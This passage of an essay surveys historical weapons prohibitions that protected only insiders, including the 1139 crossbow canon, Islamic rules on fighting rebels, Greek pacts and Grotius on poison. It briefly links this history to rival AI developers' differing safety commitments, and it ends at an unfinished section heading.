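# Weapons prohibitions that bound only an in-group, why they eroded, and what this suggests for AI safety agreements

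## How a weapons ban can bind some and leave others out

A weapons prohibition is a rule that forbids people or states to use, make or keep some kind of weapon. Such rules go back more than two thousand years. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu legal text, forbade poisoned, barbed and fire-tipped weapons in battle, and since 1990 states have concluded treaties against chemical weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. Many prohibitions have protected only certain groups, such as fellow believers, "civilized" nations or the states that had signed, and the people who made these rules stayed free to use the weapon on anyone else.

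A partial-scope prohibition is a ban that protects or binds only the members of a defined group and does not restrict how they treat anyone else. Members are insiders and everyone else is an outsider, whether the group is defined by faith, status or signing an agreement. Unlike a universal ban, a partial-scope prohibition lets insiders keep the weapon, train with it and use it on outsiders. Whether this is why such bans eroded is an unsettled historical question. It has some current relevance because companies and governments developing artificial intelligence have begun to make safety commitments that some of their rivals do not share. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed the record of weapons bans for the related purpose of judging which limits on military AI states might agree to and keep.

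### Faith, status and signature

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Catholic Church, forbade the use of bows and crossbows "against Christians and Catholics". Protection depended on shared faith rather than on signing an agreement, so an outsider could presumably gain it only by converting.

Other bans draw the boundary by judged status, meaning that insiders decide whether other people are fit for the rule. Nineteenth-century lawyers made this a doctrine, the standard of civilization, which gave full rights under the law of war only to states judged civilized. Governments can also draw this line without writing it down. Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), a blog essay on international politics, says that after the First World War governments saw gas as something to avoid but reacted less when it was used outside the industrialized, "civilized" world. Governments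 responded little to Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s compared with Syria's in 2013.

Most modern bans bind only the states that have formally accepted the treaty, which are called its parties. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states gave up exploding bullets weighing less than 400 grams, but only "in case of war among themselves". Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, counts nineteen states that eventually joined.

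These boundaries differ in who controls entry. The states at St Petersburg promised to invite every state that had missed the conference to join, so an outsider could choose to become an insider. A state that others judge uncivilized must wait for them to change their minds. In practice the boundaries overlap. The St Petersburg rule formally applied to whichever states signed, but Russia had called together mainly European powers, so at first it covered a fairly exclusive group.

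### Using and owning, protecting and binding

Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some keep a technology from spreading, some forbid making or stockpiling a weapon, some cap the number a state may hold in peacetime, and some restrict use in war. The distinction between use and possession matters most for whether a ban can protect some people and leave others out. A ban on use can do this, because a state can keep its crossbows and use them only against certain enemies. This is harder with a ban on possession, because a state that has destroyed its mustard gas has none left to use against outsiders either.

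Use bans and ownership bans also fail differently. A use ban lets members keep the weapon, so a commander can break the rule immediately. All the major powers entered the Second World War with stocks of chemical weapons, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade their use. To break an ownership ban, a member must first build the weapon, which takes time and may alert other members. Scharre and Lamberth point out that ownership bans also apply in peacetime, before war increases the pressure to defect. Their weakness is that an outsider can build as much as it likes while members comply.

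A weapons ban can protect people it does not bind. The 1868 Declaration bound and protected only its parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also binds only its parties, but it protects everyone, since a party may not stockpile chemical weapons, transfer them to anyone, or help anyone do what the treaty forbids. The landmine treaty of 1997 has the same structure. A ban can also bind people without protecting them. In 1523 Henry VIII of England forbade anyone earning less than £100 a year to own a gun, which bound the poor and left the rich armed. He reversed the law in 1543, while at war with France, and authorized guns for any male of sixteen or over.

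### What pressure can do to a ban

Pressure on a ban usually comes from a war or from a rival who has the weapon. The most obvious result is that a member breaks the ban, using or keeping the weapon while still bound by the rule. The Soviet Union, for example, was building its second generation of biological weapons when it signed the 1972 convention against them.

Insiders can keep a ban in place but reclassify an enemy as, for example, a heretic or a savage, and decide that the ban never covered such people. They can get a similar result by relabelling the war. Medieval theologians and lawyers held that the Church's ban on bows and crossbows did not apply in a "just war", according to *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, a Polish article on the ban in medieval Catholic thought. A Christian on the wrong side of a just war therefore lost the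 ban's protection even though he was still considered a Christian.

A lawful exit uses a route that the ban provides. A member may give notice and withdraw, as several European states have recently done from the landmine treaty, or wait for the ban to expire. The 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, for example, had a five-year term.

Widening means extending a ban to people or states it did not first cover. New parties may join, or a later treaty may drop the old boundary. A rule may also become customary law, which is held to bind all states, whether or not they signed a treaty, because states generally follow it and accept it as law.

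A ban can erode, or lose force, through breach, reclassification or lawful exit, but one breach does not amount to erosion. Duck of Minerva, citing a 1986 article by the political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, argues that a norm can stay valid after a violation, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. Syria is a messy example. Other governments responded to its gas attacks by bringing it into the Chemical Weapons Convention, with an ambitious schedule for eliminating its arsenal, but Syria used gas again after it joined.

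### An insider with an outsider ally

A general participation clause makes a rule lapse in any war that a non-party joins. The 1868 Declaration, which banned exploding bullets, has such a clause. If two parties to the Declaration, A and B, are at war and C, a non-party, enters on A's side, the engagement ceases to be compulsory, according to the treaty text in the database of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). B was always free to fire exploding bullets at C, but now A and B may also fire them at each other.

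Of the four outcomes, lawful exit fits this case best, provided the term covers suspension as well as withdrawal. The ban's own terms release A and B for the length of one war, and neither has to give notice. Nobody has breached the ban, because no binding rule forbids the shots. B's soldiers have lost a protection they had the day before, but this isn't reclassification, because nobody has redescribed B, which is still a party to the ban.

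The clause understandably frees B from the ban, since B would otherwise face C's exploding bullets while being forbidden to use its own against A, which benefits from C's. But the clause also frees A, which has done nothing except gain an ally. The more states join a war, the more likely it is that at least one of them never signed.

The gas protocol of 1925 gives a different answer to the same case. Major powers accepted it only with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty, and Watts treats the French ones as representative. Suppose France is fighting B, a party, and B's ally C, a non-party. The protocol doesn't stop France from using gas against C, but France may not use it against B unless B's forces or allies use it first. If C uses gas, France may use it against B, even though B has kept the rule. Under the 1868 text, C's status as a non-party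 would be enough to release everyone, whereas under the French reservation C has to use gas, and France is then released only toward C's side. This too is lawful exit, though it comes close to reclassification, because B loses its protection over something its ally did. The 1993 convention has no such reservations, as Watts notes, so a party today may not use gas against either B or C.

The article *Centenary of the Declaration of St. Petersburg* allows that custom may have rescinded the general participation clause, but denies that the ban had become customary law for all states. If both points are right, the ban came to bind its parties more firmly but still did not bind other states.

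### Three explanations for erosion

One explanation for why such bans erode is that they protect only insiders. Insiders keep the weapon for use on outsiders, so they have it at hand when they fall out with each other. They are also constantly tempted to redraw the line between insiders and outsiders. If this explanation is right, a partial ban should hold up less well than a universal ban on an equally useful weapon, and it should start to break down in cases involving outsiders, their allies, and people whose membership is in doubt.

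A rival explanation is that the crossbow ban failed because the weapon was so useful in war, and that the ban would have failed just as fast if it had protected everyone. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control at all, and they read Watts as agreeing. By the eleventh century, a crossbow bolt could pierce the best armour a knight could buy.

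Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slow troops down and spoil their aim, yet most states have kept it off the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth credit much of this restraint to reciprocity, meaning that each side holds back because the other does, and only for as long as it does. Reciprocity makes it harder to test whether a ban protected only an in-group, because it also leaves enemies who cannot reply in kind unprotected. Japan, for example, used gas in the Second World War against China, which had none.

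The third, more hopeful explanation is that partial scope was a stage on the way to a universal rule. The gas ban began with reservations about who deserved restraint and lost them by 1993. Scharre and Lamberth also find that successful agreements tend to build on earlier ones. But hindsight can make this explanation look stronger than it is, because almost any rule that is universal today had a narrower predecessor. A fair test has to include the narrow bans that never became universal, and the crossbow canon looks like one of those.

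Cases where the weapon's usefulness and the ban's breadth predict different outcomes can separate these explanations. The exploding bullet may be such a case. Armies have broken the letter of the 1868 ban, since they now routinely fire explosive rounds under 400 grams at equipment, but they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a body. A very partial ban on a weapon of modest value has thus more or less held in spirit, which is hard to reconcile with the view that leaving some parties out is enough to make a ban fail.

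### Why the famous cases mislead

The appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's survey lists 44 attempts at arms control. They code six as failures, six as short-lived or later collapsed, three as having unknown results, and the remaining 29 as at least partly successful. The successes include bans on weapons on the moon, on the seabed and in Antarctica, and Scharre and Lamberth say that many successful examples concern weapons that are not particularly effective. A state shows little restraint when it gives up something it never wanted, so the number of successes is less encouraging than it looks.

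The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is probably the most cited example of a successful weapons ban. It still allows armies to use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily and so serve much the same purpose. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic nevertheless offered it as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) objected in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that they had overlooked crucial differences between the two kinds of weapon.

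A weapon's usefulness also has to be judged by what soldiers believed at the time. If the only evidence that a weapon was useful is that the ban on it failed, no case could count against the claim that usefulness makes bans fail. In the spring of 1915, gas was untested and might have broken the stalemate in the trenches. By 1939 the same armies knew that it would not change the outcome of a battle and that the enemy would reply in kind. Gas was no less horrible by then, and a ban was in place at the start of both wars.

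Failed bans are also misremembered. Writers often cite the crossbow canon as the classic futile weapons ban, although it may not have concerned war at all, according to one commentary that Watts cites. Restraint is easier to overlook, because weapons that nobody built get little attention and later observers tend to assume they could never have worked. According to Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that governments delayed or dropped, states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. For the oldest rules, often no record of compliance exists, so a text that forbids poisoned arrows may show that warriors avoided them, or that they used them so often that someone had to object.

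AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* avoids the problem of useless weapons by collecting only cases in which an actor stood to gain a good deal from a technology and held back anyway. These cases can show how restraint comes about when the temptation is real, but not how often actors resist it, because the collection excludes cases where they gave in.

Scharre and Lamberth record each ban's legal force, type, success and motive, but not whom it protected. Their table lists the crossbow canon as a failed use ban, a few rows above the failed 1907 rule against bombing undefended cities, without noting that the canon covered only Christians. The table could support the usefulness explanation, but it can't be used to test whether a ban's limited scope mattered.

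## Weapons rules among Greeks, Muslims and Christians before 1500

The crossbow canon of 1139 is the best-known early weapons ban that protected only insiders. Greek writers also described limits that held only among Greeks, and Muslim jurists restricted what an army could do to other Muslims. It is often unclear whether rules this old existed or whether anyone followed them. A case can count as erosion only if it is reasonably clear that the rule existed and that people followed it.

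### The missile ban of the Lelantine War

Probably around 700 BC, Chalcis and Eretria, two cities on the Greek island of Euboea, fought over the Lelantine plain between them. The geographer Strabo, writing some seven centuries later, reports that the cities agreed on conditions for the fight. He cites a pillar in the sanctuary of Artemis Amarynthia, near Eretria, that "forbids the use of the long-distance missiles" (translation reproduced in Kosmos Society, 2018). He does not claim to have seen the pillar.

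The historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, makes a broader claim without naming a war. He says the ancients agreed to use against each other "neither secret missiles nor those discharged from a distance", because they thought only hand-to-hand fighting was decisive. The words "against each other" would make this a partial-scope prohibition, but neither writer mentions anyone the cities were still free to shoot.

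Krentz (2002), in *Fighting by the Rules*, doubts most of this. The agreement on Strabo's pillar is the only one of its kind on record, despite what Polybius says about the ancients in general. Polybius and Strabo probably both relied on the fourth-century BC historian Ephorus, and Krentz reports Everett Wheeler's argument that Ephorus invented the pact. The catapult was new and frightening in Ephorus's day, and an ancestral agreement against missiles would have made a good protest against it.

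A fragment by the seventh-century BC poet Archilochus gives Strabo only weak support. It predicts that the lords of Euboea will use few bows and slings and will fight with swords. *The Lelantine War*, in Ancient World Magazine, mentions that some readers have taken this to describe a contest in which ranged weapons were outlawed. But a ban would have meant no bows or slings at all, and the lords may have used swords by preference rather than by agreement. The same article cautions that very little evidence about the war survives and that even its name is modern.

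Krentz adds that the agreement, if it was real, was an exception. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus told light-armed men to throw rocks and javelins at the enemy from behind the shields of the armoured troops. A Corinthian vase of about 640 BC shows fully armed infantrymen each carrying two spears, one of them a javelin. Fifth-century Greeks also tended to call recent customs old. The people of Elis once refused to let a Spartan king pray for victory, citing an "old custom" that Greeks did not consult oracles about wars against other Greeks. Yet in 432, roughly a generation earlier, Sparta had consulted Delphi about a war with Athens.

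Greek armies eventually pushed archers and javelin-throwers out of the main infantry line, but Krentz dates this to about the time of the Persian Wars and gives a tactical reason. At Marathon in 490 BC, the Athenians faced Persians who liked to shoot before they closed. The Athenians charged at a run with only hand-to-hand weapons, and it worked so well that their infantrymen came to regard it as the model of proper fighting. So Greeks gave up missiles in the line while fighting outsiders, the opposite of what we would expect from a ban among insiders. They still used missiles outside the line. In 460 BC, Athenian light-armed troops surrounded a body of trapped Corinthians and stoned them all to death.

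An exception for outsiders did not cause a failure here, whether or not Wheeler is right that the ban never existed. If it did exist, no source records a breach, and the use of missiles in later Greek wars was not one, because those armies had never joined the pact.

### Plato's two sets of rules

Plato's *Republic*, from the first half of the fourth century BC, has the clearest Greek argument for treating insiders and outsiders differently in war. In Book V, Socrates says that Greeks are kin to each other and that barbarians (non-Greeks) are their natural enemies. He calls a fight with barbarians war but a fight among Greeks civil strife, which both sides should conduct as people who expect to be reconciled. The citizens of his ideal city would therefore not enslave Greeks, ravage their land or burn their houses, though they could carry off the year's harvest. His companion Glaucon agrees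 and adds that they should treat barbarians the way Greeks were then treating one another.

Fire is the closest thing to a weapon on this list. Glaucon's remark also shows that Greeks had little restraint toward each other for the rules to build on. A character in a work by Xenophon, a contemporary of Plato, says that by universal custom the people and property of a captured city belong to the captors.

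Plato advised Greeks not to dedicate weapons taken from other Greeks in their temples, and Krentz observes that such offerings were already declining. Excavators have found none at the sanctuary of Isthmia from after about 470 to 450 BC, and few at Olympia from after the 430s. Krentz reads this as a new custom meant to soften wars among Greeks. The historian Victor Davis Hanson attributes it to there being fewer infantry battles.

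No surviving source shows a city adopting Plato's rules as a whole, so they can hardly have eroded. Greeks were already burning each other's houses when Plato proposed that they burn barbarian houses instead, so his permission did not lead them to do it.

### Water at Delphi

The Amphictyonic League was an association of Greek peoples that looked after the sanctuary of Apollo at Delphi. In a speech of 343 BC, the Athenian orator Aeschines recited what he presented as its ancient oath. The members swore not to destroy any member city or cut one off from running water, in war or in peace. The promise about water covered only member cities. Members also swore to march against anyone who broke these promises, destroy his cities, and punish anyone who robbed the god.

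According to later tradition, the league fought the First Sacred War early in the sixth century BC against Kirrha, a town near Delphi whose people had offended against the sanctuary. Pausanias, a travel writer of the second century AD, says that Solon of Athens diverted the river that supplied the town. When the defenders held out on wells and rainwater, Solon put hellebore, a poisonous plant, into the river and let it flow back. The defenders drank the water, got diarrhoea and abandoned the walls. Other ancient writers credit other men with the poisoning.

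If Kirrha was an insider, this looks like a ban that members got round by expelling one of their number first. Sacrilege puts a town outside the league, and its former partners may then do to its water what they had sworn not to do. It would be a very neat example, but the evidence for almost every part of it is weak:

- **Membership.** The league's members were whole peoples rather than single towns, and Aeschines describes the people of Kirrha as a lawless tribe that had wronged the league, which makes them sound more like outsiders.
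- **Date.** Aeschines puts the oath at the league's beginnings, but Krentz associates it with the time of the war itself. It may have come too late to protect Kirrha.
- **Authenticity.** A version of the oath inscribed at Athens in 380 BC lacks the promise not to destroy member cities, and Krentz quotes the historian John Davies calling the war itself "a plausible hypothesis, but no more".
- **Coverage.** The oath as Aeschines gives it concerns cutting off water. It does not mention poison, which European nations would much later forbid among themselves.

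Even if the story is true, the league may not have needed to expel Kirrha, because the oath already provided for destroying a member that broke it. Kirrha would then have lost its protection as a punishment under the ban's own terms. If the league instead relied on calling Kirrha an outsider, the exception for outsiders did cause the failure, since the label would have made no difference if the oath had protected everyone's water. This is the only Greek case in which the exception might have caused the failure, and it is too poorly attested to be strong evidence.

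### Muslim rebels and unbelievers

The Islamic rules are much better documented, at least as law. Khaled Abou El Fadl's *Rebellion and Violence in Islamic Law* (2001) traces how Muslim jurists developed a separate body of law for rebels. They defined a rebel as a member of a group with real strength that opposed the ruler because of some interpretation of religion or justice, even a mistaken one. Rebels remained Muslims, and the ruler could fight them to bring them back to obedience but not to destroy them. The jurists relied heavily on the example of Ali, the fourth caliph, who fought other Muslims from 656 and, according to tradition, told his men not to chase those who fled or kill the wounded.

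Many jurists extended this restraint to weapons. Al-Mawardi, who worked in Baghdad in the eleventh century, listed eight differences between fighting rebels and fighting unbelievers or apostates. The last was that the ruler's army should not set up stone-throwing engines against rebels, burn their homes or cut down their palm trees. Ibn Qudama, writing in Damascus about two centuries later, ruled out fire, siege engines and flooding against rebels because these methods kill people who are not fighting. Jurists were generally more willing to allow such methods against a fortress held by unbelievers, citing a report that the Prophet Muhammad had used a siege engine at Taif in 630.

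The rule had two exceptions. The ruler's troops could use fire or engines if rebels surrounded them and they had no other way to escape. Ibn Qudama also allowed the army to use these weapons on rebels who had used them first, a condition much like France's reservation to the 1925 gas protocol. Some jurists set few limits to begin with. Al-Shaybani, an early authority of the Hanafi school, saw no harm in shooting, flooding or burning rebels, so on this point his school gave Muslims little more protection than unbelievers had.

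Both exceptions depended on how much danger the army was in and on what the rebels had done, and neither required denying that the rebels were Muslims. A rule that protected everyone could have included the same exceptions. The outsider exception had a more practical effect, because armies that besieged unbelievers had a reason to own siege engines and to know how to use them.

A ruler who wanted to avoid the rule could also deny that his opponents were rebels. He could call them bandits by denying that they had any serious interpretation, or apostates by denying their faith. Either label took away the special protections given to rebels. This is a fairly pure case of reclassification, and the law encouraged it by making so much depend on the label.

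It is harder to know how often commanders obeyed, because law books record what jurists thought and only occasionally what armies did. The most notorious attacks came before jurists had worked out the doctrine and written down the rules, so they were not breaches. In 683 and again in 692, armies of the Umayyad caliphs bombarded Mecca with siege engines to defeat a rival caliph, and the Kaaba, the holiest shrine in Islam, burned during the first siege. These attacks show that Muslim rulers would use such engines on Muslims when a throne was at stake, and that they did not need to use them on outsiders first. This suggests that the exception for unbelievers coexisted with the rule's weakness but did not cause it.

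### What the council of 1139 forbade

At least five hundred prelates attended Pope Innocent II's Second Lateran Council, according to Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Second Lateran Council*. Canon 29 forbade practising "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against "Christians and Catholics", in a translation quoted on the forum History Stack Exchange. The penalty was anathema, a solemn exclusion from the Church.

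Medieval Sourcebook's *Tenth Ecumenical Council* reproduces H. J. Schroeder's older translation, which has "slingers" instead of "crossbowmen". The Latin word, *ballistarii*, comes from a term that covered several kinds of launching weapon. All the translations include archers, so the canon applied to ordinary bows whichever version is right.

The 1139 ban had precedents. The historian Daniel Marek writes in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* that an English synod at Winchester set penances for soldiers in 1076, including a separate penance for archers of three periods of forty days. In 1097 Pope Urban II forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, and the council of 1139 added bows.

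Schroeder thought the canon was not about war but seemed to refer to a kind of tournament in which men shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager. He was probably wrong. The council's worry about dangerous sports gives this reading some support, but the council had already dealt with tournaments in canon 14, which has its own penalty, the loss of Christian burial. The words "against Christians and Catholics" also fit a shooting match badly. If the danger was to competitors and bystanders, there was little reason to specify their religion, and hardly anyone would have needed permission to hold archery contests against Muslims. Medieval lawyers, who were much closer to the text, discussed the canon as a rule about war.

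The council's other canons make the military reading more plausible. They forbade fighting from Wednesday evening to Monday morning and protected priests, merchants and peasants at all times. Arsonists had to pay for the damage and then spend a year "in the service of God either in Jerusalem or in Spain", the two places where Christians were at war with Muslims. The council was trying to reduce violence at home but was willing to send violent men abroad.

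### How church lawyers narrowed it

Canon 29 took almost a century to become part of the Church's general law. Gratian, whose collection of church law became the standard textbook soon after the council, left it out. The Dominican lawyer Raymond of Peñafort put it into the book on criminal law in the *Decretals*, the official collection that Pope Gregory IX issued in 1234.

Commentators generally allowed bows and crossbows against infidels and heretics, as Marek shows, but they disagreed about war among Christians. A few, including Raymond, Richard the Englishman and John of God, took the canon literally and applied it even to a Christian fighting in a just cause. Raymond's handbook for confessors, however, exempted war against pagans and "persecutors" of the faith, and also reported the arguments of lawyers who disagreed with him. Most commentators before 1234 thought that a just war permitted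 every means, and later ones kept the ban for unjust wars only.

Hostiensis, a cardinal and one of the most influential church lawyers of the thirteenth century, interpreted the ban inconsistently. He divided wars into seven kinds and applied the ban to two: "judicial" war, which a judge authorizes to impose order, and "wilful" war, which an unauthorized aggressor wages. He exempted "Roman" war against infidels. Yet he also held that all means were allowed in a just war, and he classified judicial war as just. He added that a pope could tolerate unusually deadly weapons without guilt as long as he did not directly order their use.

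By 1298 another Dominican, John of Freiburg, had limited the ban to unjust wars in a handbook that priests used when hearing confessions. He defined a just war as one that a lawful authority fought to restore its rights or to repel an attack, and nearly all rulers thought their own wars were just. The penalty also weakened. Commentators, citing an earlier lawyer, Huguccio, held that an archer did not normally incur the anathema automatically and that a judge had to impose it.

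The lawyers thus allowed the banned weapons to be used against Christians while accepting that the targets were Christians. They based their argument on the theory of just war, not on the exception for infidels. That theory had permitted Christians to fight each other for centuries, and the lawyers could have used it even if canon 29 had protected everyone.

### Whether anyone obeyed

Several popular accounts say that kings at first respected the ban. We Are The Mighty, a military website, says they tried to follow it for a few years. RallyPoint's *On August 30, 1146 European leaders outlawed the crossbow* gives the ban a date that matches no known council and says that Conrad III of Germany and the "Kingdom of Flanders" complied.

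Flanders was a county, never a kingdom. A History Stack Exchange user who looked for the origin of this claim found Flemish town laws that banned shooting inside the walls but not outside them. These were safety rules, and Flanders had many archery and crossbow guilds with their own patron saints.

The Conrad story is a little harder to dismiss, because the same participant found it in a military encyclopedia and in a 1961 magazine article. The article, Jack Rothman's "Unilateral Disarmament: 1139 A.D.", says that Conrad kept crossbows out of his armies for thirteen years and failed to persuade other rulers to join him. But Conrad died in 1152, exactly thirteen years after 1139, so someone may well have counted the years from the council to his death and assumed that he complied throughout. Because the forum thread cites no twelfth-century document, the story is best treated as a legend that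 suited the Cold War debate about disarmament.

The canon covered the bow as well as the crossbow, but another common claim is that the Church banned the crossbow alone. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The Crossbow in Battle* and *The Medieval Crossbow as Surgical Instrument* (2012) both repeat it, and the latter also credits Pope Innocent III with forbidding the weapon. Urban II's earlier rule may explain the crossbow-only claim. The attribution to Innocent may come from old law books, such as González Téllez's 1690 commentary, which puts his name at the head of the chapter on archers in *Titulus XV. De Sagittariis*. The crossbow-only version makes the ban look like panic over a new invention, but European armies had used the bow for as long as they had existed.

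All the evidence of actual practice contradicts this. Richard I of England promoted the crossbow in France from about 1185, and in 1199 he died of a crossbow wound. An inventory of the French crown's military stores from the early thirteenth century lists 278 crossbows and 266,000 arrows. When the Lombard League, an alliance of Italian cities, renewed its treaty in 1231, it required 1,500 crossbowmen on foot. Marek, who collects these figures, also cites Gerald of Barri, a churchman who around 1185 recommended mixing archers with cavalry against the Irish, who were Christians, though Gerald considered them barbarous.

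Stacey, in *The Age of Chivalry*, says that soldiers entirely ignored the bans on bows, and that the papacy itself hired hundreds of crossbowmen for its wars against the emperor Frederick II. A lawyer could have defended this, since Frederick was excommunicated for much of the conflict and Raymond's exception for persecutors of the faith might have covered him, but there is little sign that anyone thought a defence was needed. Matthew Strickland's *War and Chivalry*, in a passage quoted in the forum thread, says commanders ignored the ban because the weapon was effective. By the fourteenth century, when gunpowder arrived, the Church had stopped trying to distinguish between weapons.

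### Whether the exception for infidels sank the ban

The strongest argument for blaming the exception for the ban's erosion is that it kept crossbows legitimate. A Christian ruler could train and pay crossbowmen because he might need them against Muslims, and churchmen encouraged him to. The friar Fidentius of Padua advised recruiting units with bows and crossbows against the Saracens, and in 1250 the crusader castle of Safed had a garrison of 300 crossbowmen. Nobody could demand that a king disband such men, and once he had them he could also use them against Christians.

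In the case of a related rule, the ban on clergy carrying weapons, an exception made for fighting outsiders did spread back home. Between 1049 and 1095 at least thirteen church councils condemned priests and monks who carried weapons. In 1119 attackers killed some 300 pilgrims between Jerusalem and the River Jordan, and the next year a council at Nablus, in the crusader kingdom, decided that a cleric who bore arms in defence was not at fault. Lawrence Duggan, in a chapter of Larson and Massironi's *The Fourth Lateran Council and the Development of Canon Law* (2018), traces how the prohibition collapsed over the following century, beginning in the Holy Land and ending in Rome.

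Christian armies were already shooting at other Christians before canon 29. The crossbow had returned to European warfare early in the eleventh century, before the First Crusade, and armies had never stopped using archers. The shooting continued after the canon, with no noticeable pause in which a habit learned abroad could have spread back to Europe.

The exception probably made the ban a bit easier to ignore, but I expect a universal ban would have failed at least as quickly, because rulers would have had to face Muslim archers without archers of their own.

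 This is a guess about something that never happened, but it fits the way the literal reading of the canon fared even among lawyers.

Medieval Christians sometimes fought each other under rules meant for outsiders, though these rules concerned prisoners rather than bows. Stacey describes "Roman war", in which the defeated had no right of ransom and the victor could kill or enslave them. In theory it was for use against pagans, but Christian commanders occasionally declared it on each other by raising a red banner, as the French did at Crécy in 1346. Their usual excuse was that the enemy had betrayed his lord, so he lost his protection for disloyalty rather than for his faith.

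Such cases stayed rare, and the custom of taking knights prisoner for ransom suggests that narrow scope was not why canon 29 failed. That custom protected an even smaller group than the canon did, since it excluded armed peasants and townsmen, whom knights could massacre at will, yet it lasted for centuries. A living captive was worth money, every knight knew that he might be captured next, and by the time of the Hundred Years War military courts were hearing disputes over ransoms. An archer who spared a Christian knight under canon 29 got nothing for it, and the knight's own side was probably shooting back.

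## From Christendom to "civilized nations", 1625 to 1868

Knights kept the custom of ransom because any of them might need it one day. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius explained the European ban on poison similarly in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), a founding work of international law. He thought kings had probably started the ban. Arms protect a king's life better than other men's, but they are little use against poison, so every king is safer if none of them uses it.

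Grotius thought the law of nature, by which he meant rules that reason alone could discover, let anyone entitled to kill an enemy do it with a sword or with poison. He traced the ban on poison to the law of nations, which rested on what peoples had agreed to and practised, and not all of them had agreed to this ban. Using poisoned weapons, he wrote, broke a law "not indeed of all nations, but of European nations", and of any others that reached Europe's standard. Ancient writers had described Parthians, Ethiopians and others poisoning their arrows or spears.

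This boundary is based on status, whereas the canon of 1139 based it on faith. But it limits whom the ban binds more clearly than whom it protects. Grotius praised the emperor Tiberius for refusing an offer to poison the German leader Arminius, whom the Romans considered a barbarian. Nothing in Grotius's discussion of poison permits Europeans to use it against non-Europeans.

Grotius did make exceptions for outsiders elsewhere. In a war between sovereigns, neither side could hire a man to betray and murder his own commander, but nations did not punish such treachery when the victim was a robber or pirate. Fouling an enemy's water with something other than poison was generally lawful, and Grotius noted that Solon and the league at Delphi had thought it lawful against barbarians. He also cited the missile ban of the Lelantine War, a pact that Ephorus may have invented some two thousand years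 earlier, as a legal precedent for agreements to reduce the dangers of war.

The ban on poison suggests that a rule can last even if its membership is limited. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as a centuries-old custom that states first codified in 1899. Armies may not always have obeyed it, but lawyers continued to treat it as law.

### Poisoned bullets and square bullets

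On 27 August 1675, France and the Holy Roman Empire, then at war, agreed at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets. The historian Kim Coleman, quoted by International Business Times, calls this the first international agreement in modern history to prohibit such weapons. The ban was to last only as long as the war, according to Solis's *Gas, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Treaties*.

Each side got this protection by promising the same to the other, without having to meet a standard of religion or civilization. The agreement did not protect the Dutch, whom France was also fighting. It is weak evidence about erosion because it was never meant to last, but it is an early case of an agreement defining who was protected, nearly two centuries before St Petersburg.

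Religion still influenced thinking about weapons. On 15 May 1718 James Puckle, a London notary, received a patent for a large flintlock gun with a revolving cylinder. His design provided round bullets for use against Christians and square ones for use against Turks, presumably because he expected square bullets to make worse wounds. No rule stopped a buyer from firing square bullets at Christians, but Puckle evidently expected customers to find the distinction reasonable.

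Nobody built the square-bullet version, according to Forgotten Weapons' *Puckle Gun (Video)*, which describes the gun as a defence against Ottoman pirates in small, fast boats. The Royal Navy tested the weapon in 1717 and rejected it. *The First Patient Machine Gun* (McClain, 2023), a collector's account of buying one, puts the total made at three. The gun fired quickly for its time, at more than sixty rounds in seven minutes according to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Arms and Armour Virtual Collection*. The only known sale was of two guns for an expedition to the West Indies, where Britain's main rivals were Christian powers, and there is no good evidence that anyone fired one in battle. The gun can therefore illustrate an attitude but is not evidence of how Europeans fought Turks.

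### Who counted as civilized

In the nineteenth century, lawyers turned Grotius's remark about Europe's standard into a doctrine called the standard of civilization. European governments, later joined by the United States, mostly decided who met the standard, and law professors supplied the categories. In 1883 the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples. He gave full legal recognition to civilized peoples and partial recognition to barbarous ones, a group in which he put Turkey, Persia, China, Siam and Japan. Savage peoples received only what he called natural or merely human recognition.

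No treaty listed the requirements for full membership. A state generally had to show that its government controlled its territory and could keep its treaties, and that its courts would protect foreigners and their property. It also had to maintain regular diplomatic relations and follow the European law of war. Europeans expected it to give up customs they considered barbarous, such as slavery and polygamy, which left plenty of room for prejudice. The requirement to follow the law of war was particularly one-sided, because an outsider had to show restraint toward states that did not yet accept a duty to show it the same restraint.

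The European powers admitted other states to the "civilized nations" in stages. In the Treaty of Paris of 1856, which ended the Crimean War, they declared the Ottoman Empire admitted to the advantages of European public law. But they kept their own consular courts on Ottoman soil because they did not trust Ottoman judges with their citizens. Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models, and in 1894 Britain agreed to give up its courts there in 1899.

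Conference invitations were another sign of acceptance. *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences* (Hayashi, 2017) lists the 26 states that met at The Hague in 1899 to discuss arms and the laws of war. All five states that Lorimer had called barbarous attended, but no African state did. China and Siam still had foreign courts on their territory, so attending did not mean equal standing.

Many peoples could not join weapons treaties because they had no recognized state, and so no government that could sign one. International law at the time dealt only with relations between states, as Hayashi explains, and treated whatever happened inside a state's territory as that state's own affair. Once a European power had annexed a territory, it could call resistance there a rebellion, to which weapons treaties did not apply.

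Some rules of the period were not limited to an in-group. In 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln issued the Lieber Code to govern Union troops. Article 16 ruled out "the use of poison in any way", even though the Union regarded its enemies as rebels. The Union bound its own soldiers without first requiring a promise from the Confederacy.

### The exploding bullet

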